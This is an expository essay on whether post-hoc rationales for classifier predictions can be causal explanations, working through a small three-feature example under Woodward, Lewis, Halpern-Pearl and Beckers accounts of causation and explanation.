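# Can a Rationale Selected After a Classifier's Prediction Be a Causal Explanation of It?

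## Classifiers, rationales and the order in which they are produced

A classifier is a function that assigns an input one of several labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or a type of cancer for a tissue scan. Many classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at those numbers why a particular input got its label. So people often run a second program, which picks out a few words, pixels or data fields as the explanation. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) made up this one-line review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose a classifier labels it negative, and a second program then highlights "disappointed".

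A reader might take the highlight on "disappointed" to mean any of three things about why the label came out negative. The first is that the highlighting itself helped produce the label. The second is that the word did, so a different word in its place would have changed the outcome. The third is only that the word fits the label, so the classifier still returns "negative" when given "disappointed" alone. One of these claims can be true while another is false, since "disappointed" could fit the label even if a different word determined it. In Jacovi and Goldberg's story, the label depends on "Iran", and replacing that word with "Hawaii" would make it positive. They meant the story as a warning about a different design from the one just described, but it applies to this one too.

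Some terms will recur. The classifier's output is its *prediction*, right or wrong. A *rationale* is a subset of the input's features (words, pixels, fields) that someone offers as the explanation of a prediction, and the procedure or model that chooses it is the *selector*. *Masking* means hiding features from a model, either by deleting them or by putting a placeholder value where they stood. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, write the masked input as

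e(x) × x + (1 − e(x)) × mask-token,

where x is the input and e(x) is a string of ones and zeros, with a one for each feature that the selector keeps. Kept features retain their values and their positions; the placeholder replaces everything else. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather call the kept words a "highlight", because "rationalization" attributes a human intent to the program, but "rationale" is the commoner term.

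### Two orders of work

In a *select-then-predict model*, a selector first chooses some of the input features, and a predictor then receives only those features. Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola introduced this design for text in 2016. According to *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025), their selector gives each word a probability of belonging to the rationale and samples a set of words using those probabilities. The selector and predictor are trained together, so the predictor learns to recover the correct label from the selected words while the selector learns to pick words that help.

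In *post-hoc selection* the classifier predicts from the full input, and only afterwards does the selector choose a rationale for that fixed prediction. As causal graphs, with each arrow running from a cause to its effect, the two designs look like this:

```
Select-then-predict:    input → rationale → prediction

Post-hoc selection:     input → prediction
                        input → rationale ← prediction
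```

In a select-then-predict model, the input can affect the prediction only through the rationale. This does not by itself make the rationale a good explanation. Under post-hoc selection, the classifier predicts from the full input, and the rationale is then selected based on both the input and the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend a version of this order that they call predict-select-verify. Its last step checks that the classifier, given only the selected words, returns the label it gave to the whole text.

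The graphs do not show that a post-hoc selector may run the classifier hundreds of times on altered copies of the input while it looks for a rationale. Each of these runs produces its own output, but none of them changes the prediction being explained, which came from an earlier run on the unaltered input.

### How a post-hoc selector works

The simplest selectors use an *attribution method*, which scores each feature by its importance to the prediction. Some methods use the gradient, the rate at which the classifier's score for a label changes as the feature changes slightly. Occlusion methods hide part of the input and record how the output changes. LIME, a widely used method, perturbs the input many times and fits a simple, readable model to the classifier's responses. The selector then ranks the features by score and keeps the top K, or the best-scoring run of K consecutive features.

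Choosing a method and K is a nuisance, and some selectors automate it. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in a case. One of their two selectors tries several attribution methods and several lengths on each document. It masks each candidate and keeps the one whose masking changes the classifier's output probabilities most. Candidates had to be unbroken passages of at least five tokens (words or pieces of words), and the selector could return several passages per document, since a legal decision rarely rests on one.

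A second approach dispenses with scores and searches directly for a good mask, one input at a time. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, do this with a method called MaRC. They give each word i a mask value λᵢ between 0 and 1 and blend the input x with an uninformative input b:

x̃ = λ · x + (1 − λ) · b.

For text, b is a row of padding tokens, the filler that language models such as BERT learn to disregard in training. A value of λᵢ near 1 keeps the word, and a value near 0 replaces it almost entirely with filler. The complement, x̃ᶜ = (1 − λ) · x + λ · b, keeps what x̃ hides and hides what it keeps. The method then adjusts the mask, by the same kind of gradient-based optimisation that trains neural networks, so as to minimise

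−L(x̃, c) + L(x̃ᶜ, c) + Ω_λ + Ω_σ,

where L scores how strongly the classifier favours class c. The first term rewards a mask whose kept words suffice for c. The second penalises leaving evidence for c among the hidden words. Ω_λ grows with the square of the average mask value and so pushes towards short rationales. Ω_σ favours smoothness: each word's weight spills over onto its neighbours along a bell curve, and the penalty encourages wide curves, so that the result tends to consist of phrases and not scattered words. The classifier's own parameters stay as they were throughout. One rationale takes hundreds of runs of the classifier, which for BERT means two to three minutes.

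The result depends on the choice of L. Brinner and Zarrieß tried two choices with the same image classifier and the same picture of an animal. When L rewarded only what distinguishes the class from other classes, the mask kept the head and the tail. When L mostly rewarded anything that indicates the class, even if it also indicates others, the mask covered much more of the animal.

The third approach is to train a selector on many inputs against a *frozen* classifier, one whose parameters no longer change. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, used such a selector, POST-EXP, as a baseline for their own method. They trained a predictor on full reviews, froze it, and then trained two selectors, one to find words that raise the predictor's score for "positive" and one to find words that raise its score for "negative". Both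 selectors were limited in how many words they could choose and how scattered those words could be. For any review, POST-EXP therefore offers a rationale for the label the predictor gave and another for the label it did not give. This is useful for listing pros and cons, but it also means that a plausible-looking set of words is available whichever label the predictor gave.

Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Are Compact Rationales Free?*, apply the same idea to pathology. Their classifiers label a digitised slide of tissue, cut into many small tiles, and a small added network, the selector, learns to score the tiles. The selector is trained to keep tiles that, on their own, give the frozen classifier high confidence in the label, and to drop tiles that, on their own, give it low confidence. The classifier's prediction is the same with or without the selector, because the full slide bypasses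 it. When Jung and colleagues instead trained the classifier along with the selector, the classifier's validation AUC, a measure of how well it separates the classes, fell by more than 15 points within two epochs (passes through the training data).

### Structural causal models and do(X = x)

To say exactly what an arrow in such a graph means, researchers use *structural causal models*. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, lists the parts: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; the variables inside it; a function for each inside variable, which gives its value from those of its direct causes; and a probability distribution over the background variables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example, with equations such as

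Flame = Gas level × Igniter
Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on.

When the gas is on high (3), the igniter is pressed (1) and the meat is on the grill (1), the flame is 3 and the meat is well done (3).

An *intervention* sets one variable from outside and leaves the rest of the system to respond as it normally would. Pearl writes this as do(X = x), which means replacing the equation for X with X = x and keeping every other equation. Someone who gets a low flame by pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match has performed do(Flame = 1). The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level is still 3 because the flame is not one of its causes.

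An input can predict a classifier's output perfectly without affecting it, so observing an input's value is different from intervening to set it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give a minimal example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. A function has two yes/no inputs and returns the first, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data the two inputs always agree, and each is 1 half the time. Among cases where the second input is 1, the output Y is always 1, so its average, E[Y | X₂ = 1], is 1. But if we set the second input to 1 and let the first vary as before, the average output, E[Y | do(X₂ = 1)], is 1/2, the same as without the intervention.

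The two orders can be written as equations, with X for the input, R for the rationale and Y for the prediction. A select-then-predict model computes R = s(X) and then Y = p(R). Post-hoc selection computes Y = f(X) and then R = s(X, Y). Anyone who can run a classifier can intervene on X by feeding in a different input. It is harder to say whether *masking* a word is the right sort of intervention.

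### Explaining the model and explaining the world

"Why is this review negative?" can mean either why the classifier returned "negative" or why the review is actually negative. For the review about Iran, only the first question has an answer, because Jacovi and Goldberg intend the label as a mistake.

Even when a classifier labels a film review correctly, its causal structure differs from the one in the world. A reviewer's low opinion of the film causes the word "disappointed" to appear in the review, whereas inside the classifier that word is one of the causes of the label. Janzing and colleagues therefore distinguish an object's true features from the inputs given to the algorithm, and they stress that Y is the system's output, not a property of the outside world. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) states more bluntly that the causal structure under study is the model's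 and that it "a priori has nothing to do with the one in the world".

In practice the two questions get mixed up, often because of which label the selector targets. Namazov and colleagues point out that an earlier version of MaRC selected evidence for the correct label. They switched to the predicted label because a deployed classifier has no access to correct ones. Jung and colleagues train their selector towards the slide's true label and use the predicted class in a separate variant. The choice makes no difference when the classifier is right, but when it is wrong, a selector that targets the true label collects evidence for a label the classifier did not output. Puli and colleagues make the same distinction using probabilities. In their account, a method that finds features predictive of a label explains the data if the labels come from the data, and the model if they come from the model.

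Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a good explanation of a good model cannot on its own tell us about the world. A scientist can check that the model is *reliable*, meaning that its predictions match real outcomes, and that the explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it correctly describes how the model reached its prediction. Neither check, even with a perfect score, compares how the model works with how the thing it predicts works. Oh and Jin allow that such explanations can suggest hypotheses, provided that outside theory or experiment supports them. The argument seems right, and the reviewer's "disappointed" illustrates it. A classifier could label every review correctly by inferring the opinion from the word, even though the opinion caused the reviewer to write the word.

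Namazov and colleagues found that their models' "reasons" for predicting violations differed substantially from those of legal experts, despite strong scores on tests of faithfulness. A lawyer may well find that alarming in a classifier, but it is a weak objection to the rationales, since an accurate account of a program that does not work like a lawyer ought to look odd to lawyers.

### An example with three features

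A classifier small enough to check by hand makes the later arguments easier to follow. It has three yes/no features, a, b and c, and the rule

f(a, b, c) = a if c = 1, and b if c = 0.

The example adapts one from Puli and colleagues, in which the label matches the feature that c indicates only nine times in ten. Here it always matches. They also give a text version, in which a review reads "My day was [b] and the movie was [a]", with 1 standing for a favourable adjective and 0 for an unfavourable one. The last sentence of the review is either "that is it" (c = 1) or "reverse the adjectives" (c = 0). The output is the verdict on the movie, 1 for positive and 0 for negative.

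| a (movie) | b (day) | Output if c = 1 ("that is it") | Output if c = 0 ("reverse the adjectives") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prediction to explain is the output 1 for the input (1, 1, 1), "My day was great and the movie was wonderful. That is it." Under do(a = 0), the movie is described with a negative word such as "dreadful", and the output drops to 0. Under do(c = 0), the last sentence becomes an instruction to swap the adjectives, so the output depends on b instead of a. It stays at 1 because b = 1.

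## What makes an explanation causal

Setting a to 0 in the input (1, 1, 1) changes the prediction, whereas setting c to 0 leaves it at 1. The philosopher James Woodward (2003) made facts of this kind central to explanation. In his view, a good explanation lets us answer a "what-if-things-had-been-different question" about how the outcome would have changed if the factors we cite had been different. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI* (explainable AI), aims to turn this idea into formal definitions. Others have done the same, and their definitions disagree even about a classifier with three features.

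### Woodward's conditions

Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, applies Woodward's conditions to classifiers. An account M causally explains why Y = y by citing X = x if and only if

1. M's generalisations are at least roughly accurate, and X and Y really had the values x and y;
2. according to M, Y = y under an intervention that sets X = x;
3. some possible intervention would set X to a different value x′, and M correctly gives the different value y′ that Y would then take.

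In Watson's example, a program diagnoses a patient, Jack, with a rare disease, although he has no symptoms. The company that licenses the program tells Jack and his doctor to accept the diagnosis because the program is very accurate. The company's claim may be true, but it fails the third condition because it doesn't show what would have led to a different diagnosis. If the doctor reruns the program with a lower heart rate and the rest of Jack's data unchanged, and the program no longer diagnoses the disease, she can say that Jack's heart rate was causally responsible for the original output.

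A highlight on "heart rate" alone would give her less information. It identifies X, but she would have to guess which other heart rate would have produced which other diagnosis.

The conditions rely on the notion of an intervention, and not every deliberate change qualifies. A barometer's needle moves before a storm because air pressure affects both, and pushing the needle does not bring on a storm. But an experimenter who looks at the air pressure first, and always sets the needle to match, will still find that needle and storms go together. Similarly, patients may recover after a doctor gives them an inert drug, because of the placebo effect. To rule out such cases, Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock put four requirements on an intervention I on X with respect to Y, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists:

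- I is the only cause of X, so X no longer responds to its usual causes.
- I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X, as giving the inert drug does.
- Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X, as air pressure does for the experimenter who looks at it first.
- I leaves all other causes of Y unchanged, apart from those on the path from I through X to Y.

These requirements use causal language, so they cannot reduce causation to something non-causal. They are still useful because none of them is about whether X affects Y, so an experimenter can check them before knowing the answer. Pearl's do(X = x) is open to the objection that it assumes the link in question, because the equations it leaves unchanged include the one that links X to Y.

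With a classifier, replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" meets the requirements easily, though it is disputed whether masking the word does.

Woodward (2007) also gives a general test: X causes Y if and only if there are possible interventions on X under which the two would be correlated. Feature b passes this test because, across a mix of reviews, some of which end "reverse the adjectives", changing b sometimes changes the output. But this is a claim about the classifier in general, like "smoking causes lung cancer". A rationale concerns one prediction, so it needs a claim like "David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer". Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, calls the first kind *type causality* and the second *actual causality*.

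### Lewis and the problem of backups

The simplest test of actual causality is the lawyers' "but for" test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. David Lewis made this *counterfactual dependence* the basis of a theory of causation in 1973, and Watson notes that the inventors of "counterfactual explanations" for machine learning cited Lewis as their source. Applied to one feature at a time, the test identifies the *difference-makers*, which are the features whose change alone would have changed the prediction. At (1, 1, 1), a is the only difference-maker, because (0, 1, 1) gives 0 while (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) both give 1.

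The phrase "with the other features as they were" matters because changing one feature can change others. Beckers describes a bank that grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. An applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 is turned down. If the savings stay fixed, the applicant needs an income just above 100,000. But people who earn more also save more, and in Beckers's model an income just above 85,000 would have been enough. The first figure explains the bank's formula, since entering a different income does not change the savings entered. The second is better advice for an applicant who plans to earn more.

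Lewis and Woodward also read counterfactuals differently. For Lewis, "if X were so, Y would be so" is true when Y holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which X holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a case where Y is 3 if and only if X is 1.5, and X is in fact 1.5. On Lewis's reading, "if X were between 1 and 3, Y would be 3" is true, because X is already in that range and no world is more like the actual world than itself. On an interventionist reading it is false, because setting X to almost any value in that range gives a different Y. The interventionist reading suits classifiers better. On Lewis's reading, "if the review had contained some adjective for the movie, good or bad, the label would have been positive" would be true of (1, 1, 1).

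The but-for test has a more serious problem when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. In one of Halpern's examples, lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned it down. The forest would still have burned without the lightning, or without the match, so the test counts neither on its own as a cause of the fire. The same problem can easily arise with classifiers. If a program returns "negative" whenever it finds at least one word from a list of insults, and both "dull" and "dreadful" are on the list, then removing just one of them from "a dull and dreadful film" doesn't change the prediction.

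In another of Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Most people are confident that Suzy's throw was the cause and Billy's was not, yet Suzy's throw fails the but-for test because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. Feature c at (1, 1, 1) fails the test for a similar reason, with b as the backup.

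### Halpern and Pearl's actual causes

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 that was meant to handle backups, and they updated it in 2005. Halpern modified it again in 2015, and the version below is the modified one. X may be one variable or several. X = x is an *actual cause* of an outcome if:

- **AC1.** X = x and the outcome both actually occurred.
- **AC2.** There are other values x′ for X, and a (possibly empty) set W of other variables, such that setting X to x′ while holding W at its *actual* values would have prevented the outcome.
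- **AC3.** No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. To handle the Suzy and Billy example, Halpern adds a variable for whether each rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock did not hit it. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle does not break, so her throw is a cause. No choice of facts to hold fixed makes Billy's throw a cause.

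The earlier versions let W take values it did not actually have, such as Billy not throwing, so they needed an extra condition to exclude the false causes this allowed. The condition in the 2001 version was too weak. Suppose a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and fires his own gun. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C loads and fires his. The 2001 definition counts A's loading as a cause of death because it allows us to imagine that B fired and C did not.

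Under the modified definition, feature a is by itself an actual cause of the prediction at (1, 1, 1), while neither b nor c is. But setting both b and c to 0, so that the review reads "My day was awful and the movie was wonderful. Reverse the adjectives", changes the output to 0. Neither change does this alone, so b = 1 and c = 1 *together* are an actual cause. This is odd, because a program that follows the rule literally checks c, finds a 1, and returns a without ever reading b.

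Halpern discusses a case with the same structure. An assassin who has poison decides at the last minute not to use it. A bodyguard, unaware of this, puts an antidote in the victim's coffee, and the victim survives. The antidote and the absence of poison together are a cause of the survival, though the antidote alone is not. Halpern finds this not so unreasonable but grants that intuitions may differ. To avoid this result, he offers a requirement he developed with Hitchcock, that an imagined situation counts as evidence of causation only if it is at least as normal as the actual one. Poisoned coffee without an antidote arguably fails this requirement. Dismissing b and c in the same way, on the grounds that hardly any review ends with "reverse the adjectives", would make the verdict depend on which reviews are normal, and the classifier's rule doesn't specify that. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults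 and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already concluded that there must be more to causality than structural equations.

There is another remedy, which is to describe the program in more detail. Split its work into two steps,

p = a AND c
q = b AND (NOT c)
output = p OR q,

so that p is 1 when the program gets its 1 from a, and q is 1 when it gets it from b. At (1, 1, 1), p is 1 and q is 0. Hold q at 0 and set c to 0. Now p is 0 too, and so is the output. That makes c = 1 an actual cause by itself. Since the pair b and c now contains a smaller cause, it fails AC3, and b drops out altogether. Halpern does much the same with the forest fire. Once he adds variables for how the fire came about, the lightning and the match each become a cause, where before they were only parts of one. He calls this a feature of the definition, since someone who puts the mechanism into the model presumably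 cares about it.

### Sufficient sets

A *sufficient set* is a set of features that fix the prediction when held at their actual values, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any member makes it insufficient. At (1, 1, 1) there are two minimal sufficient sets, {a, c} and {a, b}. If a and c are both 1, the program returns a, which is 1. If a and b are both 1, both adjectives are favourable, so the output is 1 whether or not the last sentence swaps them. The pair {b, c} is not sufficient, because when c is 1 the output depends on a.

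Under Beckers's definition, roughly, a fact is an actual cause if it belongs to a minimal sufficient explanation that would not be sufficient with some other value in its place. Beckers proves that if no input influences another, every member of a minimal sufficient set is an actual cause. He stresses that real features are rarely independent in this way. Savings, for example, depend on income. But the inputs to a classifier are independent in the required sense, because anyone can change one word in a file without changing the next. So b = 1 is an actual cause, as is c = 1.

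The accounts give these verdicts on the prediction at (1, 1, 1):

| Account | a = 1 | b = 1 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test on single features | cause | no | no |
| Halpern and Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | cause | cause | cause |
| Halpern 2015, inputs and output only | cause | only jointly with c | only jointly with b |
| Halpern 2015, with steps p and q | cause | no | cause |
| Beckers | cause | cause | cause |

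The accounts all agree about a. For the other two features, "the cause of the prediction" has no meaning until someone specifies an account. Halpern admits that he knows of no convincing way to argue that one definition is right, and hopes only to show that his is useful. For explaining what the program did with this review, the row with p and q seems the most useful, because it lists as causes the features that the program checked and leaves out the one it didn't check. It is also the only row that requires looking inside the program.

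*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) defines explanation, as distinct from cause, in terms of sufficiency. The definition is relative to a fixed set of contexts, which for an image classifier are possible images. A set of pixel values explains a label if setting those values guarantees the label in every context, and if at least one of the values is part of an actual cause of the label in every context where the values and the label all occur. There must be at least one such context, and no proper subset of the values may meet both conditions. Chockler and Halpern prove that the actual-cause condition follows from the others when the inputs are independent and some setting of them would change the label. With all eight inputs as contexts, {a, c} and {a, b} both explain the output at (1, 1, 1).

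They accept that a prediction can have more than one explanation. A picture may be labeled "cat" because of the ears and nose, and equally because of the tail and hind paws. The explanation also depends on the choice of contexts. If every review considered ends with "that is it", c never varies, and a alone becomes the explanation.

Chockler and Halpern also let the requirements hold with high probability instead of always, which causes a problem with rare events. Suppose a classifier labels a scan "no tumour". Nearly all scans get that label, so almost any single pixel value goes with it nearly all the time. Changing that pixel along with some others can usually produce an image labelled "tumour". The pixel therefore scores well on both requirements even though it explains nothing. To fix this, they take the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and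 require scores very close to 1. An explanation of "no tumour" then has to include pixels from all the likely tumour sites.

### What the hearer already knows

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, separate causes from explanations in a different way. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match, and both matches are needed to burn the forest. Each match is a cause of the fire, but telling an investigator about only one arsonist explains little, since she will ask who the accomplice was.

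Their definition starts from the set of situations that the hearer considers possible, all of which include the outcome. A fact explains the outcome for that hearer if it is a cause, possibly with some extra detail, in every one of those situations where it is true, and if no part of it would meet this condition on its own. They rely on an earlier version of actual cause than the modified one. The hearer must also not already know the fact, so it has to be true in some of those situations and false in others.

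This requirement is awkward for rationales because the person who sees the highlighted word "wonderful" usually has the whole review in front of her. If she also knows the classifier's rule, she considers only one situation possible, and on this definition nothing can explain the prediction to her. More often she knows the review but not the rule. Halpern and Pearl allow for this by letting an explanation include part of the causal model. In an example they borrow, a Mr Johansson has lung cancer, and someone who knows that he worked with asbestos needs to hear that asbestos causes lung cancer. If she already knew that but not what his job was, she would need to hear about the job instead. A highlight has to work like the first explanation and tell the reader something about the classifier, because it tells her nothing new about the review.

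Later work on images drops parts of this definition. Chockler and Halpern keep the set of situations but drop the requirement that the hearer not know the fact. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) also drops the set and defines explanations for a single image, because the broader definition gives much less intuitive results for images.

### This label rather than that one

Watson argues that every explanation of a prediction answers a question of the form "why this output as opposed to that one?" With two labels, there is only one alternative, so it can go unstated. With more labels, the answer can depend on the alternative, as in an example that Halpern and Pearl take from Jonathan Bennett. Heavy rain falls in April, there are electrical storms in May and June, and in June lightning sets fire to a forest. Without the rain, the forest would have burned in May. So the April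 rain is a cause of the fire happening in June *as opposed to* May, but not a cause of there being a fire.

The two animal masks that Brinner and Zarrieß produced for one picture differ for a similar reason. The mask with only the head and tail is a reasonable answer to "why this animal rather than another?", while the larger mask is an answer to a question without that contrast.

The cause can also need a contrast. Another of Beckers's loan applicants has an income of 250,000 and plenty of savings. Either alone is enough for the loan, so the application would have succeeded whatever the income. On Beckers's definition, earning 250,000 *rather than 200,000* is still an actual cause, because 200,000 would not have been enough by itself, but earning 250,000 rather than 240,000 is not, because 240,000 would have been. Highlighting "income" in a list of fields does not distinguish between these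 two claims.

### Causes and mechanisms

Adding a third step to the small classifier, r = a AND b, and changing the last line to output = p OR q OR r leaves the output the same for all eight inputs, because the old program already returned 1 when a and b were both 1. At (1, 1, 1), however, r is 1, so the output stays at 1 if we hold q at 0 and set c to 0. Under the modified definition, c is no longer a cause by itself, and b and c together are a cause once again. The two programs differ in what caused this prediction, even though no experiment that only changes inputs and records outputs can distinguish them.

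Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the internal workings of neural networks, and they want explanations that capture this difference. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe their aim as "explaining why by explaining how", a phrase from the philosophy of biology. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the process from beginning to end without gaps. They distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's internal states, layer by layer. The two-step version is a behaviourally faithful explanation of the three-step program, but not an explanatorily faithful one, because its intermediate steps don't match the program's.

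A rationale lists inputs and does not describe any steps, so by this standard it cannot be a mechanistic explanation, but it may still be a causal one. Jack's doctor met Woodward's conditions without seeing the program's code, and she learned something true and useful. There is also no obvious point at which a mechanism has been described in enough detail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves hold that one can interpret a network only at a given level of precision, and that the right level depends on what the explanation is for. However, input-output experiments cannot distinguish between rival claims like those about b and c.

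### Explanations that are not causal

For much of the twentieth century, leading philosophers tried to define explanation without mentioning causes. On the *deductive-nomological* account, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948, we explain an event by deducing it from a law of nature and the particular conditions. The best-known problem with this account is that it permits explanations in the wrong direction. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, but not the reverse, even though the same laws let us deduce the height from the shadow. The same problem arises with the little classifier. Given the rule, c = 1 and an output of 1, we can deduce that a = 1, but the output does not explain why the review praised the movie.

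On *unification* accounts, developed by Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher, we explain phenomena by showing that many different ones fit the same pattern of argument. A statement such as "this classifier relies on the last adjective in nearly every review" would explain a prediction partly in that way, by showing that it is one of many. On *statistical relevance* accounts, X explains Y if knowing X changes the probability of Y. By that standard, the ignored second input in Janzing and colleagues' example explains the output, although setting it has no effect.

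On Bas van Fraassen's *pragmatic* account, an explanation answers a why-question, and the context determines both the alternatives and what counts as relevant. A contrast alone does not make an explanation pragmatic in a strong sense. Woodward and Ross (2021), in *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, call a pragmatic theory "thorough-going" only if some dependence on context remains after the context is spelled out. "Why positive rather than negative?" does not meet that standard, because once someone has asked it, the program determines whether changing *a* would have changed the label.

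Woodward and Ross leave open whether some answers to why-questions are non-causal. If some are, they remark, even a better theory of causation would be only part of a theory of explanation. Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, think that language researchers will need non-causal explanations because, in their view, some parts of a neural network do not allow the clean interventions that a causal explanation requires.

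## Whether an explanation given after the decision can be causal

Woodward's conditions are about what an explanation cites, and they do not mention when anyone gives it. Yet timing is what makes many people suspicious of post-hoc selection. By the time the selector highlights "disappointed", the classifier has already returned "negative". Written out as an argument, the suspicion runs like this:

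1. Under post-hoc selection, the rationale comes after the prediction.
2. Nothing that comes after a prediction helped to cause it.
3. A causal explanation of a prediction must itself be one of its causes.
4. So a post-hoc rationale is not a causal explanation of the prediction.

Step 2 holds even if someone reads the highlight and retrains the classifier, since that would affect only later predictions. (Saying exactly when a selector has no influence takes more care, because training can link the selector to the classifier.) Step 1 is ambiguous. A rationale is a set of words, and although "disappointed" was selected after the classifier ran, it was already in the review before then.

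Step 3 is false. A coroner who examines a body and writes that the person died of carbon monoxide poisoning may be right about the cause, even though the report played no part in the death. If a causal explanation had to be a cause of the thing it explains, no coroner, historian or crash investigator could give one. A causal explanation has to *cite* causes correctly, and one written after the event can do that.

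Whether the act of selecting influenced the prediction is a separate question from whether the selected words did. Take the review "My day was great and the movie was wonderful. That is it." The small classifier f returned 1 for it, and only a change to "wonderful" would have changed that output. Suppose one post-hoc selector highlights "wonderful" and another highlights "great". Neither selector influences the prediction, since both act after it, but only the first correctly identifies the word that made the difference.

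A coroner's report explicitly gives a cause of death, but a highlighted word has no stated meaning of its own. The highlight can't be true or false until someone specifies whether it means that the label depended on the word or only that the word fits the label. Many selectors come without such a statement, so readers supply their own interpretation, probably a causal one.

### Accidental truth

A better objection is that a selector given the output can pick whatever words fit it, so even when it picks the real causes, it may do so by luck. This objection does not rest on the mere fact that the rationale was selected after the prediction.

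A selector could have a list of favourable adjectives and highlight the last one in the review whenever the label is positive. For the review above, it would correctly highlight "wonderful". If the review ended with "Reverse the adjectives" instead, the classifier would still return 1 and the selector would still highlight "wonderful", but the output would depend on "great". The selector was right about the first review only because the last favourable adjective happened to be the one the output depended on.

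This objection is sound, but it applies only to selectors whose choice of words does not depend on the real causes of the prediction. Suppose a second classifier, g(a, b, c) = b, reads only the adjective for the day. For the original review, f and g both return 1, f because of "wonderful" and g because of "great". A selector of the form R = s(X, Y) receives the same input and output for both classifiers, so it highlights the same words and must be wrong about at least one of them. To be right about both, a selector must have the form R = s(X, Y, f), with access to something that differs between the classifiers, such as their code, internal states or outputs for other reviews.

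Access to the classifier is not enough. The selector's choice must also depend on which features produced the output, so that if the same output for the same input had depended on different features, the selector would have chosen those instead. This must hold across the inputs on which people use the selector, not just for one review where it chose the right features by chance.

A selector that swaps each adjective for its opposite and reruns the classifier has such a tie. It highlights "wonderful" for f, "great" for g, and "great" for f when the review ends "Reverse the adjectives". It works after the prediction and receives the output, but this doesn't weaken the tie, because the selector needs the output to tell whether a swap changed anything. On many reviews, though, it would highlight the same words as the selector with the list, so a reader could not tell from the highlights which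 selector was used.

MaRC runs the classifier for each rationale, and POST-EXP learned from the classifier in training, so both rationales depend to some extent on how the classifier behaves. But in both cases the classifier was responding to masked inputs, and what it does when much of the text is missing may not match what it did with the whole text.

### Reasons people give for their own actions

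The same difficulty arises with the reasons people give for their actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but the real motive may have been profit if some members of the government hold stock in a low-sugar drinks firm. If so, a minister who cites child obesity gives a reason that supports the decision but did not produce it.

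Donald Davidson made this distinction central to the philosophy of action in his 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". A person can have a reason to do something but do it for a different reason. For Davidson, the reason that explains the action is the one *because of* which she acted, and this "because" is causal. Speaks (2004) notes in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* that Davidson's main argument is that there is no real alternative. Rival accounts held that a reason explains an action by justifying it or fitting it into a pattern, but a reason can do either without being the one she acted on. In the introduction to his collected essays, *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Davidson recalls reacting against a widely accepted doctrine that reasons could not be causes of actions.

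Davidson's point also applies to rationales, since a highlighted word can fit a label that did not depend on it. The rest of his theory applies less well, because he takes reasons to consist of beliefs and desires, and a classifier needs neither for the word "wonderful" to affect its output.

Davidson later saw that a fitting reason can cause what someone does without making it intentional. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens, but he does not let go intentionally. Something similar can happen with a classifier that labels every review of at least twelve words positive. Deleting "wonderful" from the twelve-word review above would change the label because it leaves eleven words, regardless of what the word means.

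Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often cannot tell which of their reasons they acted on. In one study, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and when the interviewer raised it, virtually all denied that it had any effect.

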